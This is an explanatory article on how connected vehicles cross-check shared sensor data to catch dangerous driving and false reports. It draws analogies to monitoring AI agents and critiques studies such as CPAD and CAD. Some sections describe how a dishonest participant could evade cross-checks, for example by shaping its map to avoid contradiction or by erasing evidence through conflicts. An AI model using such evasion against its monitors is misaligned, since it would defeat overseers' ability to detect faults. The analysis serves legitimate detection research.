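# How connected vehicles cross-check one another, and what that offers for detecting anomalous AI agents

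## How connected cars share what they sense

In cooperative perception, vehicles and roadside equipment share sensor data so that each has a fuller picture of the road than its own sensors provide. The original purpose was to reveal road users that a single car cannot detect. When several cars observe the same stretch of road, software can also compare their data, and a mismatch may mean that a driver is behaving dangerously or that one of the cars is sending false information. Researchers have begun to try something similar with AI agents by having several of them judge one another's work.

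Suppose a woman steps into the road from behind a van parked just before a crossing. The van hides her from a car approaching on the same side of the road. A second car, waiting on the far side of the crossing, has a clear camera view of her. It calculates her position and speed and broadcasts them by radio, so the first car can start braking before she appears. The literature calls the first car the ego vehicle, meaning the one that receives, checks and uses the shared evidence.

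A direct radio link between two cars is called vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication. If the second observer is instead a roadside unit, a fixed radio connected to a camera or laser scanner at the junction, the link is vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I). Both are forms of V2X, or "vehicle-to-everything". Cooperative perception is also called collaborative or collective perception. Wan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, treat the difference between the first two terms as one of emphasis, with "cooperative" stressing the sharing of information and "collaborative" adding coordinated action.

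*Perception Sharing for Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Using Sensor-Data-Sharing Messages* describes a version of this scene that the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) staged in Atlanta in 2025. A roadside camera detected a pedestrian crossing in front of an emergency vehicle, a roadside unit broadcast the detection, and an automated car approaching from behind yielded to the pedestrian, whom its own sensors could not detect. In simulations where delivery trucks blocked the view, sharing cut pedestrian collisions by up to 98 percent. That figure is a best case from specific test scenarios, so it can't be used to predict the effect on ordinary streets.

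### Early, intermediate and late fusion

Connected cars can share data from any of three stages of perception. First, sensors produce raw measurements, such as camera images or point clouds from lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. A neural network called an encoder then turns these into features, a grid of numbers that summarises what is where. Finally, a decoder turns the features into a list of objects, each with a box around it, a type and usually a confidence score.

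In early fusion, the other cars send raw measurements to the ego vehicle, which merges them with its own before running detection. This preserves all the detail but uses the most bandwidth. *SGCP* (2026) puts it at more than 100 megabits per second for each link, while *Selective Cooperative Perception via Blind Spot Reasoning and Agentic Dialogue* (2026) gives a figure in gigabits. In late fusion, each car runs its own detection and sends only the list of objects. For this, the same two papers give "under 10 megabits" and "several kilobits" per second, respectively. The difference probably reflects different sensors, update rates and numbers of objects more than any real disagreement.

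Most researchers have chosen a compromise called intermediate fusion, in which the cars send features. Of the 106 peer-reviewed studies that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 71 use it, 15 use late fusion and 6 use early fusion. A practical drawback is that all the cars need the same encoder. *SimBEV2X* (2026) explains that features from different networks follow different statistics, and that performance drops sharply when a system mixes them. To share an encoder, rival manufacturers might have to disclose how their perception software works.

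Features are not always small. *From Features to Reference Points* (2025) measured up to 200,000 kilobytes per second for one system's dense feature maps at five frames per second, compared with an average of about 3 kilobytes per second for a scheme that sends only the positions, speeds and sizes of objects. Features are usually smaller than raw data, but they can also be larger. *MMUSV-Sim* (2026) simulated boats on open water, where a lidar gets few returns from the background, and found that raw data took 0.101 megabytes per frame and dense features took 93.441.

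The levels also differ in how easy it is to check the senders. A list of objects is a set of claims ("pedestrian, at this spot, moving this fast") that software can compare one by one with another car's list. The ego vehicle cannot read such claims directly from a feature map, but it can instead decode the map or observe how its own output changes when it includes the map.

Late fusion still requires deciding which boxes from different cars describe the same object. The traditional method keeps the box with the highest confidence and discards those that overlap it heavily, even if a discarded box was better placed. Redmill and Srinivasan (2025), in *Misbehavior Detection in Uncertainty Aware Object Level Cooperative Perception for Motion Planning*, instead average the matched boxes. If car *i* reports a position with variance σᵢ², its weight is (1/σᵢ²) / Σⱼ(1/σⱼ²), so more precise measurements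 count for more. On recordings from two real cars, this clearly beat the traditional method. The weights depend on each sender's estimate of its own error, and neural networks tend to be overconfident, so Redmill and Srinivasan also had to calibrate those estimates.

### The two message standards

Cars from different makers can exchange detections only if they agree on a format. Europe has the Collective Perception Message (CPM), which the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) specified in *Collective Perception Service* (2023). The American counterpart is the Sensor Data Sharing Message (SDSM), which SAE International specified in standard J3224, *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (2022). Both messages carry finished detections, so sharing them is a form of late fusion.

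A collective perception message (CPM) identifies the sender and its position, may describe its sensors, and lists the objects it has detected. Todisco, Andreani and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety*, put the basic data on each object at 13 bytes and the interval between messages at 100 milliseconds to one second. With headers and security data, a message listing twenty objects takes roughly 400 bytes, so a car sending ten a second transmits a little over 30 kilobits per second. This is a small load for one car, but it adds up on a crowded road. In a simulated highway with 150 vehicles per kilometre, reception fell off fastest with distance when cars sent every object every 100 milliseconds.

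Deployment is still limited in 2026. Manufacturers have sold more than two million cars in Europe with the short-range radio ITS-G5, but the first generation of services shares only a car's own position and movement, plus warnings of hazards such as roadworks. Todisco and colleagues describe the deployment of Europe's cooperative systems as "still in its infancy" and say that sharing detections still needs large-scale field experiments. An early-2026 draft also substantially revises the CPM's rules. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Release Overview* (2026) lists documents on warnings about bad weather, stationary vehicles and wrong-way drivers, but none devoted to collective perception.

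In the United States, FHWA still lists moving from demonstrations to deployment-ready solutions as future work. GlobalAutoRegs' *SAE VRU Standards Development* reported that J3224/1, a companion standard for roadside detection, was in its final ballot, with publication planned for August 2026. Most evidence on cross-checking therefore comes from simulators and recorded datasets, with few results from real traffic.

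### Three things called an anomaly

An anomaly is a departure from what is expected, and papers on connected cars use the word for three different departures.

One kind of anomaly is dangerous driving by a road user whom the cars observe. A driver who runs a red light is anomalous even if every report about the incident is accurate, and the offending car may have no radio. Another kind is false data from a participating car, such as a report of a pedestrian who does not exist, sent because somebody has tampered with the car's messages. A third is an unintentional perception error, where the car accurately passes on what its detector produced but the detector was wrong.

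In *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide unintentional errors into missed, misplaced and invented objects. They also distinguish cases where cooperation fails to fill a gap in the ego vehicle's view from cases where it makes a correct view wrong. In the second case, the woman behind the van can vanish from the fused picture even though the ego vehicle had detected her by itself.

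A receiving car cannot easily tell false data from honest error, because a nonexistent pedestrian arrives as the same kind of bounding box whether the sender invented it or detected it by mistake. *VeriFuse* (2026) argues that in late fusion generally, fixed geometric rules can detect that two cars disagree but cannot determine why. The cause matters because a faulty detection calls for discounting one object, while tampering calls for excluding the car that sent it.

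Some of these faults can be detected without a second observer. Redmill and Srinivasan summarise a scheme by Ambrosin and colleagues that sorts anomalies by where they appear. An impossible speed is visible in a single message, and an object that jumps ten metres between messages violates a model of motion. The check depends on more than one view only when two senders place different vehicles on the same spot, or when a report contradicts the ego vehicle's own sensors.

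### Four things called consensus

"Consensus" is used even more loosely, for four distinct procedures. *Augmented VRU perception for connected vehicles demonstrated at Mcity*, a Traffic Technology Today report on a trial at a test site, says J3224 enables participants to "build consensus" on pedestrians, but the standard supplies a common way to describe them.

Learned fusion uses a trained neural network to combine the cars' features into one picture, and it need not include a step that checks whether the inputs agree. An agreement test compares what two cars report and measures how much they conflict. Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, propose such tests on a grid map of the road. Two maps conflict when a cell in the area both cars can see is occupied on one and free on the other, and the number of conflicting cells gives the severity. A car that contradicts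 several others is more suspect than a car that contradicts one. The researchers do not measure how many faults these tests would catch.

A vote counts discrete judgements and applies a threshold, for example accepting the pedestrian if three cars out of four report her. An authority that collects complaints about a misbehaving car can count them in the same way. A formal consensus protocol prescribes rounds of messages and guarantees, under stated assumptions, that all participants that follow it correctly end with the same value. This holds even if a limited number of others are Byzantine, meaning that they may behave arbitrarily, lie or collude. The shared value can still be false, because cars that follow the protocol correctly can all agree that there is a pedestrian when there is none if their sensors were wrong.

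### Counting hits and false alarms

Whatever the procedure, researchers score it by counting. Take invented figures for a detector that inspects 1,000 messages, of which 100 are false:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False message | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct message | 40 | 860 | 900 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are false, here 80 of 120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of false messages that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. The false-positive rate is the share of correct messages that it flags, here 40 of 900, or about 0.04.

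When faults are rare, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can be wrong about most of the messages it flags. If only 10 of the 1,000 messages were false and the other two rates stayed the same, the detector would catch 8 of them and wrongly flag 44 correct ones, and precision would fall to 0.15. Experiments often contain far more misbehaviour than a real road would, so the precision measured in a test does not apply to real traffic unless the proportion of false messages is the same.

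Most detectors score each message and flag those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate for every threshold gives a curve. The area under this curve, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen false message scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Antonopoulos and colleagues use the same abbreviation for a different quantity, which is accumulated over time.

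Their roundabout experiment, in which cars detect occupied space, shows that pooling data can raise recall while lowering precision. With accurate positions, recall rose from 0.82 for a single car to 0.94 for six cars together, while precision fell from 0.94 to 0.88. Together, the cars found more of the occupied space but also marked more empty space as occupied.

### What cross-checking relies on

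Papers in this field routinely call the cars "agents". Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, define a robot's autonomy as its capacity to perceive its environment and pursue its objectives without direct outside guidance. An AI agent is the software counterpart: a program, today usually built around a language model, that reads files, web pages or messages, chooses a step, carries it out with tools and reads the result. Both cars and AI agents can compare what they observe, but the comparison is informative only under three conditions.

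The accounts must describe the same scene, which for cars means the same place, at the same moment, in the same coordinates. The ego vehicle converts each report into its own frame of reference using the sender's stated position and heading, so an error in either misplaces everything the sender reports. When Antonopoulos and colleagues added position noise with a standard deviation of two metres, the six-car recall fell from 0.94 to 0.81 and precision from 0.88 to 0.70. Timing matters as much, because a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 14 metres in a second, the longest interval between CPMs. A poor satellite fix or a late message can therefore make an honest car indistinguishable from a dishonest one.

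The cars' views must also overlap. A car that cannot see behind the van has no evidence about the woman, so its failure to report her does not contradict another car's report. The fusion rule in the roundabout study accounts for this by leaving the estimate for a cell unchanged when the cell lies outside a car's field of view.

Cross-checking needs overlapping sightings, which conflicts with the purpose of sharing. Wang, Karlsson and colleagues (2026), in *ITS Fairy*, simulated a roadside server that sends a car only those objects that are missing from the car's own reports and on course for a near collision. At a lane merge behind a building, the median time left before the closest approach was at most 0.08 seconds for unassisted cars at 40 to 120 kilometres per hour, and between about 4 and 9 seconds with the server's help. These are the most valuable reports a car can receive, but by design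 its own sensors cannot confirm them, so a third observer would have to. Todisco and colleagues review methods that reduce the load on the radio channel, partly by leaving out objects that messages already include often. This removes the duplicate sightings that a check would use.

Finally, the errors must not coincide. Failures are correlated when several participants go wrong together more often than they would by chance. If two cars each miss a pedestrian with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss her with probability *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.1, that is 1 percent when the misses are independent, 5.5 percent when ρ is 0.5, and 10 percent when the cars always fail together, in which case the second car adds nothing. Low sun, fog, or using the same detector in both cars can cause correlated misses. AI agents built on the same model have the same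 problem.

Researchers often treat lost messages and sensing errors as independent, even though they can be correlated. Wang and colleagues tested robustness by dropping up to 80 percent of the server's messages, but they dropped each one independently, and they state that this does not represent the correlated losses of a real radio channel. Antonopoulos and colleagues also treat the cars' observations as independent, so their fusion rule multiplies the evidence. Suppose each car's judgement of a cell is right nine times in ten, and the cell is as likely to be occupied as free beforehand. One report of "occupied" gives a probability of 0.9. Three independent reports give odds of 9 × 9 × 9 to 1, or a probability of about 0.999. If all three cars run the same software and err on the same cells, the correct probability is still 0.9, and the computed chance of error is about seventy times too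 small. Testing whether the cars agree does not solve this, because when three cars share a fault and a fourth does not, the correct car is the one that disagrees with the rest.

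## Six simulated cars that jointly classify dangerous driving

CPAD, short for cooperative-perception-based anomaly detection, is a neural network that takes sensor readings from six neighbouring cars and classifies the group as a whole as normal or anomalous. Bastola, Wang and Razi built it to detect dangerous driving and tested it in a simulator (*Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Vehicle Perception Systems under Imperfect Communication*, 2025). Any of the cars supplying the readings may itself be driving dangerously.

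Bastola and colleagues motivate the system with an incident in which a driverless Waymo car drove towards oncoming traffic. They argue that views from surrounding vehicles might have prevented it, but their experiments do not test this claim because wrong-way driving is not among the behaviours they labelled.

### The data and the labels

The scenes come from MetaDrive, a lightweight driving simulator that Bastola and colleagues modified so that six cars drive near one another. Each car has 240 lidar beams, 12 detectors for lane lines and 12 for the edges of the road. The dataset contains 15,000 scenarios and therefore 90,000 single-car trajectories, a quarter of them anomalous. A program assigned the labels by applying five rules to the simulator's own record of each car's movement:

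- Zigzagging: the curvature of the path, computed over 40 time steps, exceeds a threshold that the researchers chose by observation.
- Sudden braking: the smoothed acceleration falls below a negative threshold.
- Sharp turning: the change in heading from one frame to the next, multiplied by the speed, exceeds 0.8.
- Lane straddling: the car crosses a lane line in more than half the steps of a moving window, and keeps doing so for longer than a set time.
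- Tailgating: the simulator's proximity detectors find another vehicle closer than a fixed distance.

CPAD has to infer the behaviour from the lidar and the two sets of detectors, because it never receives the speeds and headings these labels are based on.

Some of the labels may not correspond to danger. *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bastola, Pesé and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that uses the same rules, explains that the turning threshold of 0.8 metres per second squared comes from research on passenger comfort, where it marks the point at which 20 percent of people report discomfort. A car doing 50 kilometres per hour reaches it on a bend with a radius of about 240 metres, which is ordinary driving. The printed formula also leaves out the time between frames. If the code does the same, then at ten frames per second a turn would count as "sharp"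 only above 8 metres per second squared, which is close to the limit of a tyre's grip.

More importantly, all five rules describe one car's own motion or its distance from the next vehicle, not a hazard that only another car could see, like the woman behind the van. A car could detect its own sudden braking from its speedometer, and it isn't obvious that a second car's lidar is needed even when the speedometer can't be used.

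### From laser readings to one answer

At each time step, the model multiplies the readings of car *i* by a matrix of learned weights, the same for every car, to get a feature vector hᵢ′. It then uses graph attention, a technique that researchers have also applied to teams of language-model agents. The cars are the nodes of a graph, and the network learns how much each should draw on the others. For each pair it computes a score

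eᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU(aᵀ[hᵢ′ ‖ hⱼ′]),

where ‖ joins the two vectors end to end, a is a learned vector and LeakyReLU is a function that shrinks negative numbers. The scores become weights

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ),

which are positive and add up to 1 for each car *i*. The car's new features are the weighted sum Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ′, passed through a further simple function. A car that has lost its own data can in this way still draw on its neighbours'. Several copies of this calculation run in parallel, and the model stacks two such layers.

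CPAD then averages the features of all the cars, which gives one vector for the group at each moment, regardless of how many cars there are. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, relates these vectors across time. A learned weighting combines the sequence into a single vector, and a classifier uses it to compute a number between 0 and 1. CPAD reports an anomaly if the number exceeds 0.5.

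Bastola and colleagues say the system enables a "consensus" of the cars. They criticise voting because it ignores how a scene develops over time and how confident each participant is, and they use learned fusion instead. No car reaches its own verdict, so there are no verdicts to vote on, and CPAD does not test whether the cars' readings agree.

Because the model averages across cars, its output also cannot identify the car at fault. Every car's readings pass through the same weights, so swapping the readings of two cars does not change the result. An engineer could perhaps find that car by removing one car at a time and watching the output, but Bastola and colleagues do not try this. The averaging happens before the transformer, the part of the model that deals with time, so the transformer has no direct way to follow a single car across time steps, even though zigzagging is by definition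 something one car does over many of them.

Averaging may also dilute the evidence, since one car's dangerous manoeuvre is averaged with the normal driving of five others. Lyu, Fu and Bayen compared averaging with taking the maximum in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (2026). They trained a network to predict the movements of a car and up to six neighbours on a stretch of the US 101 freeway, and used its prediction errors as a sign of abnormal driving. Scores based on the largest error had a rank correlation of 0.31 with how often cars closed in on each other harshly, against 0.09 for scores based on the mean. The maximum also tracked short times to collision better (−0.24 against −0.09), though the mean was slightly better for sideways movement. All these correlations are weak, and CPAD may compensate for some of the dilution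 because training can adjust the features it averages. In *Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories for Automated Driving* (2021), Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues had already chosen the maximum to avoid this dilution. Their method scores each car separately, which also shows which one is behaving abnormally.

### Fewer false alarms, many misses

Bastola and colleagues compared CPAD with four standard methods. Local outlier factor (LOF) flags cases that lie in sparse regions of the data. An LSTM is an older kind of neural network for sequences, and a decision tree classifies by a series of yes-or-no questions. The supervised autoencoder learns both to compress and reconstruct its input and to classify it. The main score in the comparison, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), so it is low if either is low.

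| Method | F1 | AUC | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOF | 0.01 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Decision tree | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Supervised autoencoder | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| LSTM | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| CPAD | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is misleading here because about four-fifths of the test cases are normal. LOF detects almost nothing and still reaches 0.80, about what a program that always answered "normal" would score.

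In 1,000 test cases, about 200 would be anomalous. CPAD would catch 126 of them, miss 74 and raise about 36 false alarms. The LSTM would catch 124 but raise about 129 false alarms. CPAD therefore finds barely more dangerous driving than the LSTM but flags far less normal driving. If only 1 percent of cases were anomalous and CPAD's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about one in eight of its alarms would be correct.

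Bastola and colleagues also do not explain how they combined the six cars' labels into the single label that CPAD predicts, so it is unclear what counts as a positive case. If one anomalous car were enough to make a scenario anomalous, the share of anomalous scenarios would be at least as high as the share of anomalous trajectories, which is 25 percent in the whole dataset. The test results imply that only about 20 percent of the test scenarios are anomalous. The test set may contain proportionally fewer anomalies than the rest of the dataset, or they may have used a different rule.

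### What happens when messages go missing

Cars drop out of radio contact, so Bastola and colleagues also tested CPAD with part of the data missing. In random blackouts, a car loses its connection at scattered time steps. In sequential blackouts, it loses its connection for up to ten steps in a row, which can hide most of a manoeuvre.

| Data lost | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
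| None | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 2%, random | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 10%, random | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| 25%, random | 0.875 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 10%, sequential | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 25%, sequential | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.85 |

Bastola and colleagues conclude that CPAD maintains high accuracy with up to 25 percent of communication lost. Accuracy does stay at 0.88 with random losses, but recall falls to 0.46, so CPAD misses more than half of the dangerous driving. It classifies more cases as normal when data is missing, so it raises fewer alarms of any kind and its precision rises. In the example of 1,000 cases, it would catch about 93 anomalies instead of 126 and raise 13 false alarms instead of 36.

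The AUC falls only from 0.90 to 0.86, so a threshold below 0.5 would recover some of the lost recall but raise more false alarms. Precision jumps from 0.78 to 0.83 when just 2 percent of the data is lost, then rises by less than two points when another 8 percent is lost. The initial jump is unexplained. The blackout tests may have differed from the main test in some other way, in which case the comparison between 2 and 25 percent loss is more reliable than the comparison with no loss.

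These tests involve missing data, which is a milder problem than false data because it removes evidence without adding misleading evidence. A plain average offers little protection against false data because a single extreme value can move the average a long way. Bastola and colleagues did not test CPAD with false reports or simulate a fault shared by several cars, which averaging would not remove.

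The follow-up study did simulate rain, fog and failing lidar beams. F1 stayed above 0.80 throughout, and rose from 0.82 to as much as 0.88 when beams dropped out. The researchers suggest that noise can widen the contrast between normal and abnormal driving. But the study used one car at a time, so it cannot show what happens to a group when the same rain distorts every car's view.

### The missing one-car test

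The comparison with the baselines does not measure how much cooperation contributed. Unlike the LSTM, CPAD has graph attention and a transformer. Its inputs may also differ, since Bastola and colleagues do not specify whether the baselines received readings from one car or all six. Isolating the effect of cooperation would require training the same network on one car's readings and scoring it on the same trajectories. The paper does not include this test, although the architecture accepts any number of cars.

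An earlier experiment shows why this control matters. Wiederer and colleagues recorded human players driving two simulated cars on a two-lane highway, in 113 normal scenes and 33 abnormal ones. (Bastola and colleagues write that no multi-agent dataset of this kind existed, but this one predates theirs by more than three years.) The best version of Wiederer and colleagues' graph network, which considers the cars together, had an AUC of 0.86. A much simpler method, which treats each car separately and assumes that it keeps a constant velocity, reached 0.83. Removing the links between the cars lowered the AUC of another version of the network from 0.75 to 0.58, but even with the links that version did worse than the one-car method. The network received the exact positions of both cars, so the experiment concerns interaction between drivers and does not test what pooled sensors add.

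Pooling information can even make perception and driving worse. Some cooperative systems did worse than a single car at both when Guo and colleagues introduced communication delays and position errors.

The follow-up to CPAD went back to studying single cars. Its method, TRAP (Trajectory-Reward Guided Adaptive Pretraining), learns what good driving looks like from examples ranked by how much noise the researchers added to a competent driving program. It then adapts a small language model, DistilBERT, to predict from the early part of a trajectory whether the car will crash or leave the road. On more than 14,000 trajectories from the same simulator, with the same sensors and labelling rules, TRAP had an F1 of 0.82, precision of 0.75 and recall of 0.90.

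Those scores are not directly comparable with CPAD's. About 44 percent of TRAP's test trajectories were anomalous, against 20 percent of CPAD's cases, which favours TRAP's precision. TRAP also wrongly flagged about 23 percent of normal trajectories, while CPAD flagged about 4 percent. Both systems have an AUC of 0.90, a measure that does not depend on the share of anomalies. A detector can therefore reach the same AUC on this kind of task with one car's readings, but this doesn't show that cooperation was useless, because the two studies used different data and training.

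Other researchers could settle the question by running the one-car test on CPAD's data. Bastola and colleagues promised to release the code and dataset, but in April 2026 the paper's GitHub repository, *CPAD* by abastola0, contained only a note that the code was coming soon.

### Naming the car at fault

*CoSafe* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent system, does identify individual cars. Its roadside unit combines features from automated cars with those from its own sensors and predicts how everyone in the scene will move over the next three seconds. It then identifies the participating cars by matching the vehicles it has detected to the positions and headings those cars report, and checks whether any of their planned routes would lead to a collision, a missed stop signal, a deadlock or a stall. If so, it sends a safer route only to the cars responsible.

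In tests with seven driving systems on the InterDrive benchmark, CoSafe reduced safety violations by 88 percent on average. It identified unsafe cars with an F3 score of 0.93, where F3 is a variant of F1 that treats recall as three times as important as precision. Like CPAD, CoSafe uses a learned fusion step, but it then runs explicit checks on each car. It can flag only participating automated cars, and it accepts the position, speed and planned route that each one uploads, so a car that misreported its plan could mislead the check.

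Bicchi, Fagiolini and colleagues at the University of Pisa had addressed this problem in 2008. Their paper, *Tolerating Malicious Monitors in Detecting Misbehaving Robots*, describes a method for robots to watch their neighbours and exchange what they see, allowing for some false reports. All the robots follow a known set of traffic rules. An observer calculates what a neighbour should be doing, given the vehicles around it, and compares that with what the neighbour does.

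The observer may not see everything that affects the neighbour, so it checks whether any arrangement of hidden vehicles could explain the neighbour's behaviour. It classifies the neighbour as "noncooperative" if no arrangement could, and as "uncertain" if some arrangement could. It uses "cooperative" only if it has a full view of the neighbour's surroundings, and "unknown" if it cannot see the neighbour at all. CPAD has no "unknown" category and tends to output "normal" when it has too little data.

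Bicchi and colleagues simulate a two-lane highway where cars must return to the right-hand lane when it is free. Car 3 stays in the left lane although the right one is empty. Four other cars can see parts of the scene, but none can establish the violation alone, because a vehicle outside its view might justify car 3's behaviour. Car 3 exploits this by reporting a nonexistent sixth car in front of itself. If car 2 believed the report, it would judge car 3's behaviour correct.

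Each car therefore checks a report before using it. If it can see the vehicle, it uses its own sensor data and ignores the report. Otherwise, it accepts the reported position only if the vehicle could physically have reached it from the last confirmed one and at least *m* + 1 compatible reports support it. Here *m* is the number of malicious participants the system should withstand, which the simulation sets to 1, so two reports are needed. Car 2 accepts the position of car 5 because both car 4 and car 5 itself report it. Only car 3 reports the sixth car, so car 2 never treats it as real.

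The evidence for the scheme is a single illustrative run with five cars, without detection rates. The scheme also relies on the strong assumptions that every message arrives, that its sender is known for certain, that most of the robots around each robot are honest, and that enough of them can see each vehicle. Tolerating more dishonest robots requires denser traffic. The rules must also be explicit enough for a computer to predict a neighbour's next manoeuvre, which is easier for robots that share a program than for human drivers.

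Requiring *m* + 1 reports protects against up to *m* lying cars, but honest cars that make the same mistake also count toward that limit. If *m* is 1 and the lidars of two cars both mistake a reflection for a vehicle, their reports confirm each other. The other cars would then accept a vehicle that does not exist, and could excuse a driver's rule-breaking because of it.

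## Comparing maps of free and occupied space

The scheme from Pisa checks reported vehicles one at a time, whereas Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD) compares whole maps on which each car marks where it has seen empty road and where it has seen an object. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) presents CAD as a way to catch a participating car that sends false data. CAD also flags unintentional detection errors, but it does not assess how the cars are driven.

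### How a car draws its map

Each car builds its map from its own lidar points about ten times a second. It uses a stored road map to discard points that lie off the road. It then fits a plane to the ground, removes the ground points and groups the rest into clusters. It treats each cluster as one object and marks the area inside the cluster's convex outline as occupied.

To find free space, the software divides the surroundings into 360 one-degree sectors. Within a sector, a stretch of road is free if the lidar points there show bare ground. Everything else is unknown, including the space behind an object and anything more than about 50 metres away, where the points become too sparse.

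The finished map is a set of polygons and takes up about 10 kilobytes. Sending it ten times a second requires roughly 800 kilobits per second, about 25 times the bandwidth needed to send a collective perception message listing twenty objects at the same rate.

Lidars on different cars do not scan at the same instant, so a moving vehicle appears in a slightly different place on each map. Each car tracks its clusters from scan to scan and attaches their motion to the map it sends. The receiving car uses that motion to shift every occupied region to where it should be at the time of the receiving car's latest scan. For example, if another car measured a vehicle 80 milliseconds earlier, moving at 15 metres per second, the receiving car shifts it by 1.2 metres. It then removes the shifted regions from that map's free space.

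### The two checks

The first check compares the maps with one another. If Oᵢ is the space that car *i* marks as occupied and Fⱼ is the space that car *j* marks as free, the conflict is the overlap between them, taken over all pairs of cars:

C = ⋃ᵢ,ⱼ (Oᵢ ∩ Fⱼ)

CAD ignores overlaps below a minimum area, because imperfect alignment always leaves small ones, and raises an alert for the rest. It then merges the maps and marks conflicting regions as unknown, unless the ego vehicle has seen them itself, in which case CAD uses that vehicle's own map.

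The second check compares the merged map with the objects that the fused perception system has detected. In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues reduce it to asking whether any detected object is on free ground and whether any occupied ground has no detected object. The first case suggests that someone has invented an object, and the second suggests that someone has erased one.

This check compares detections from a neural network with maps made by plane fitting and clustering, so a mistake by the network need not recur in the map. The two are not fully independent, because both start from lidar points and every car runs the same map-making program.

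### An invented vehicle and an erased one

Suppose car A, the ego vehicle, is about to turn right, and a parked truck hides part of the road ahead. Car B has a clear view of that part and marks it as free. Car C sends false data that causes the fused perception system to report a vehicle there.

C also has to send a map. If it marks the spot as occupied, its map contradicts B's and the first check raises an alert. If it marks the spot as free or unknown, the maps do not conflict. The merged map then shows the spot as free because of B's evidence, and the second check finds a detected vehicle there.

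In the opposite case, a real van stands in the same place and C's false data remove it from the fused detections. B marks the spot as occupied. If C marks it as unknown, the merged map contains an occupied region with no detected object, and the second check raises an alert. If C marks it as free, C contradicts B and triggers the first check.

When B and C disagree about a spot A cannot see, A has no basis for choosing between them. The merged map then marks the region as unknown, so the second check can no longer use it. A dishonest car could exploit this by contradicting honest maps in many places, which would remove those places as evidence. Zhang and colleagues limit the damage by never letting another car overrule what the ego vehicle has seen.

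### Why "unknown" must not count as "free"

The example works only because A marks the hidden spot as unknown. If the software counted everything a car could not see as free, A's map would contradict B's whenever a real van stood there. A gives its own map priority over others, so it would reject B's correct report. The system would then flag the reports that make cooperative perception useful, such as the warning about the woman behind the van. It would still flag C's invented vehicle, but only because it would flag any vehicle reported in a spot A could not see.

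A cell's probability alone may not show whether cars disagree about the cell or no car has seen it. In the grid map that Antonopoulos and colleagues use, a cell that no car has seen keeps its initial probability of 0.5. If two equally reliable cars disagree about a cell, the result is also 0.5. Another observer is needed in the first case, and an investigation of the cars that reported the cell in the second, so a system has to keep the individual maps to distinguish the two cases. Antonopoulos and colleagues also propose two checks that Zhang and colleagues do not describe. An object that a car reports must lie within the area that car could see, and a car that reports its own position must appear on the maps of other cars with a clear view of that position.

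All such checks need a good estimate of what each car could see. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (Hallyburton, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) notes that many security methods assume a simple cone or circle of visibility. On a crowded street, that shape includes a lot of space hidden behind other vehicles, so a car can appear to report the absence of an object it could not have seen. CAD avoids this by requiring visible ground. But lidar data can also be false, and the paper found that 150 or fewer false points per scan could make standard geometric methods overestimate the visible area.

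### What the 91.5 percent counts

Zhang and colleagues tested CAD on scenes from OPV2V, a simulated driving dataset. They selected 300 scenes for attacks that invent a vehicle and 300 for attacks that erase one. Each scene lasts ten frames, or about one second, and includes three to five connected cars, one of which sends false data. The invented or erased vehicle is less than 30 metres from the car being deceived. The dishonest car also adjusts its own map to avoid contradicting the others, so the results depend on the second check.

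The paper's abstract reports that CAD detected 91.5 percent of attacks with a false-positive rate of 3 percent. The results for each setting look rather different:

| Fusion and false data | Attacks that worked | Attacks flagged | All errors flagged | All errors flagged, ego map only | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, invented | 86.0% | 83.8% | 80.9% | 71.7% | 2.0% |
| Early, erased | 87.3% | 81.2% | 38.0% | 24.0% | 5.6% |
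| Intermediate, invented | 90.0% | 83.4% | 80.1% | 70.4% | 2.0% |
| Intermediate, erased | 99.3% | 83.6% | 42.5% | 28.7% | 2.2% |
| Late, invented | 98.7% | 80.8% | 84.8% | 78.1% | 2.7% |

The table has no row for erased vehicles in late fusion because that attack worked only 0.3 percent of the time. It rarely works because a car that leaves a vehicle off its own list doesn't remove it from other cars' lists.

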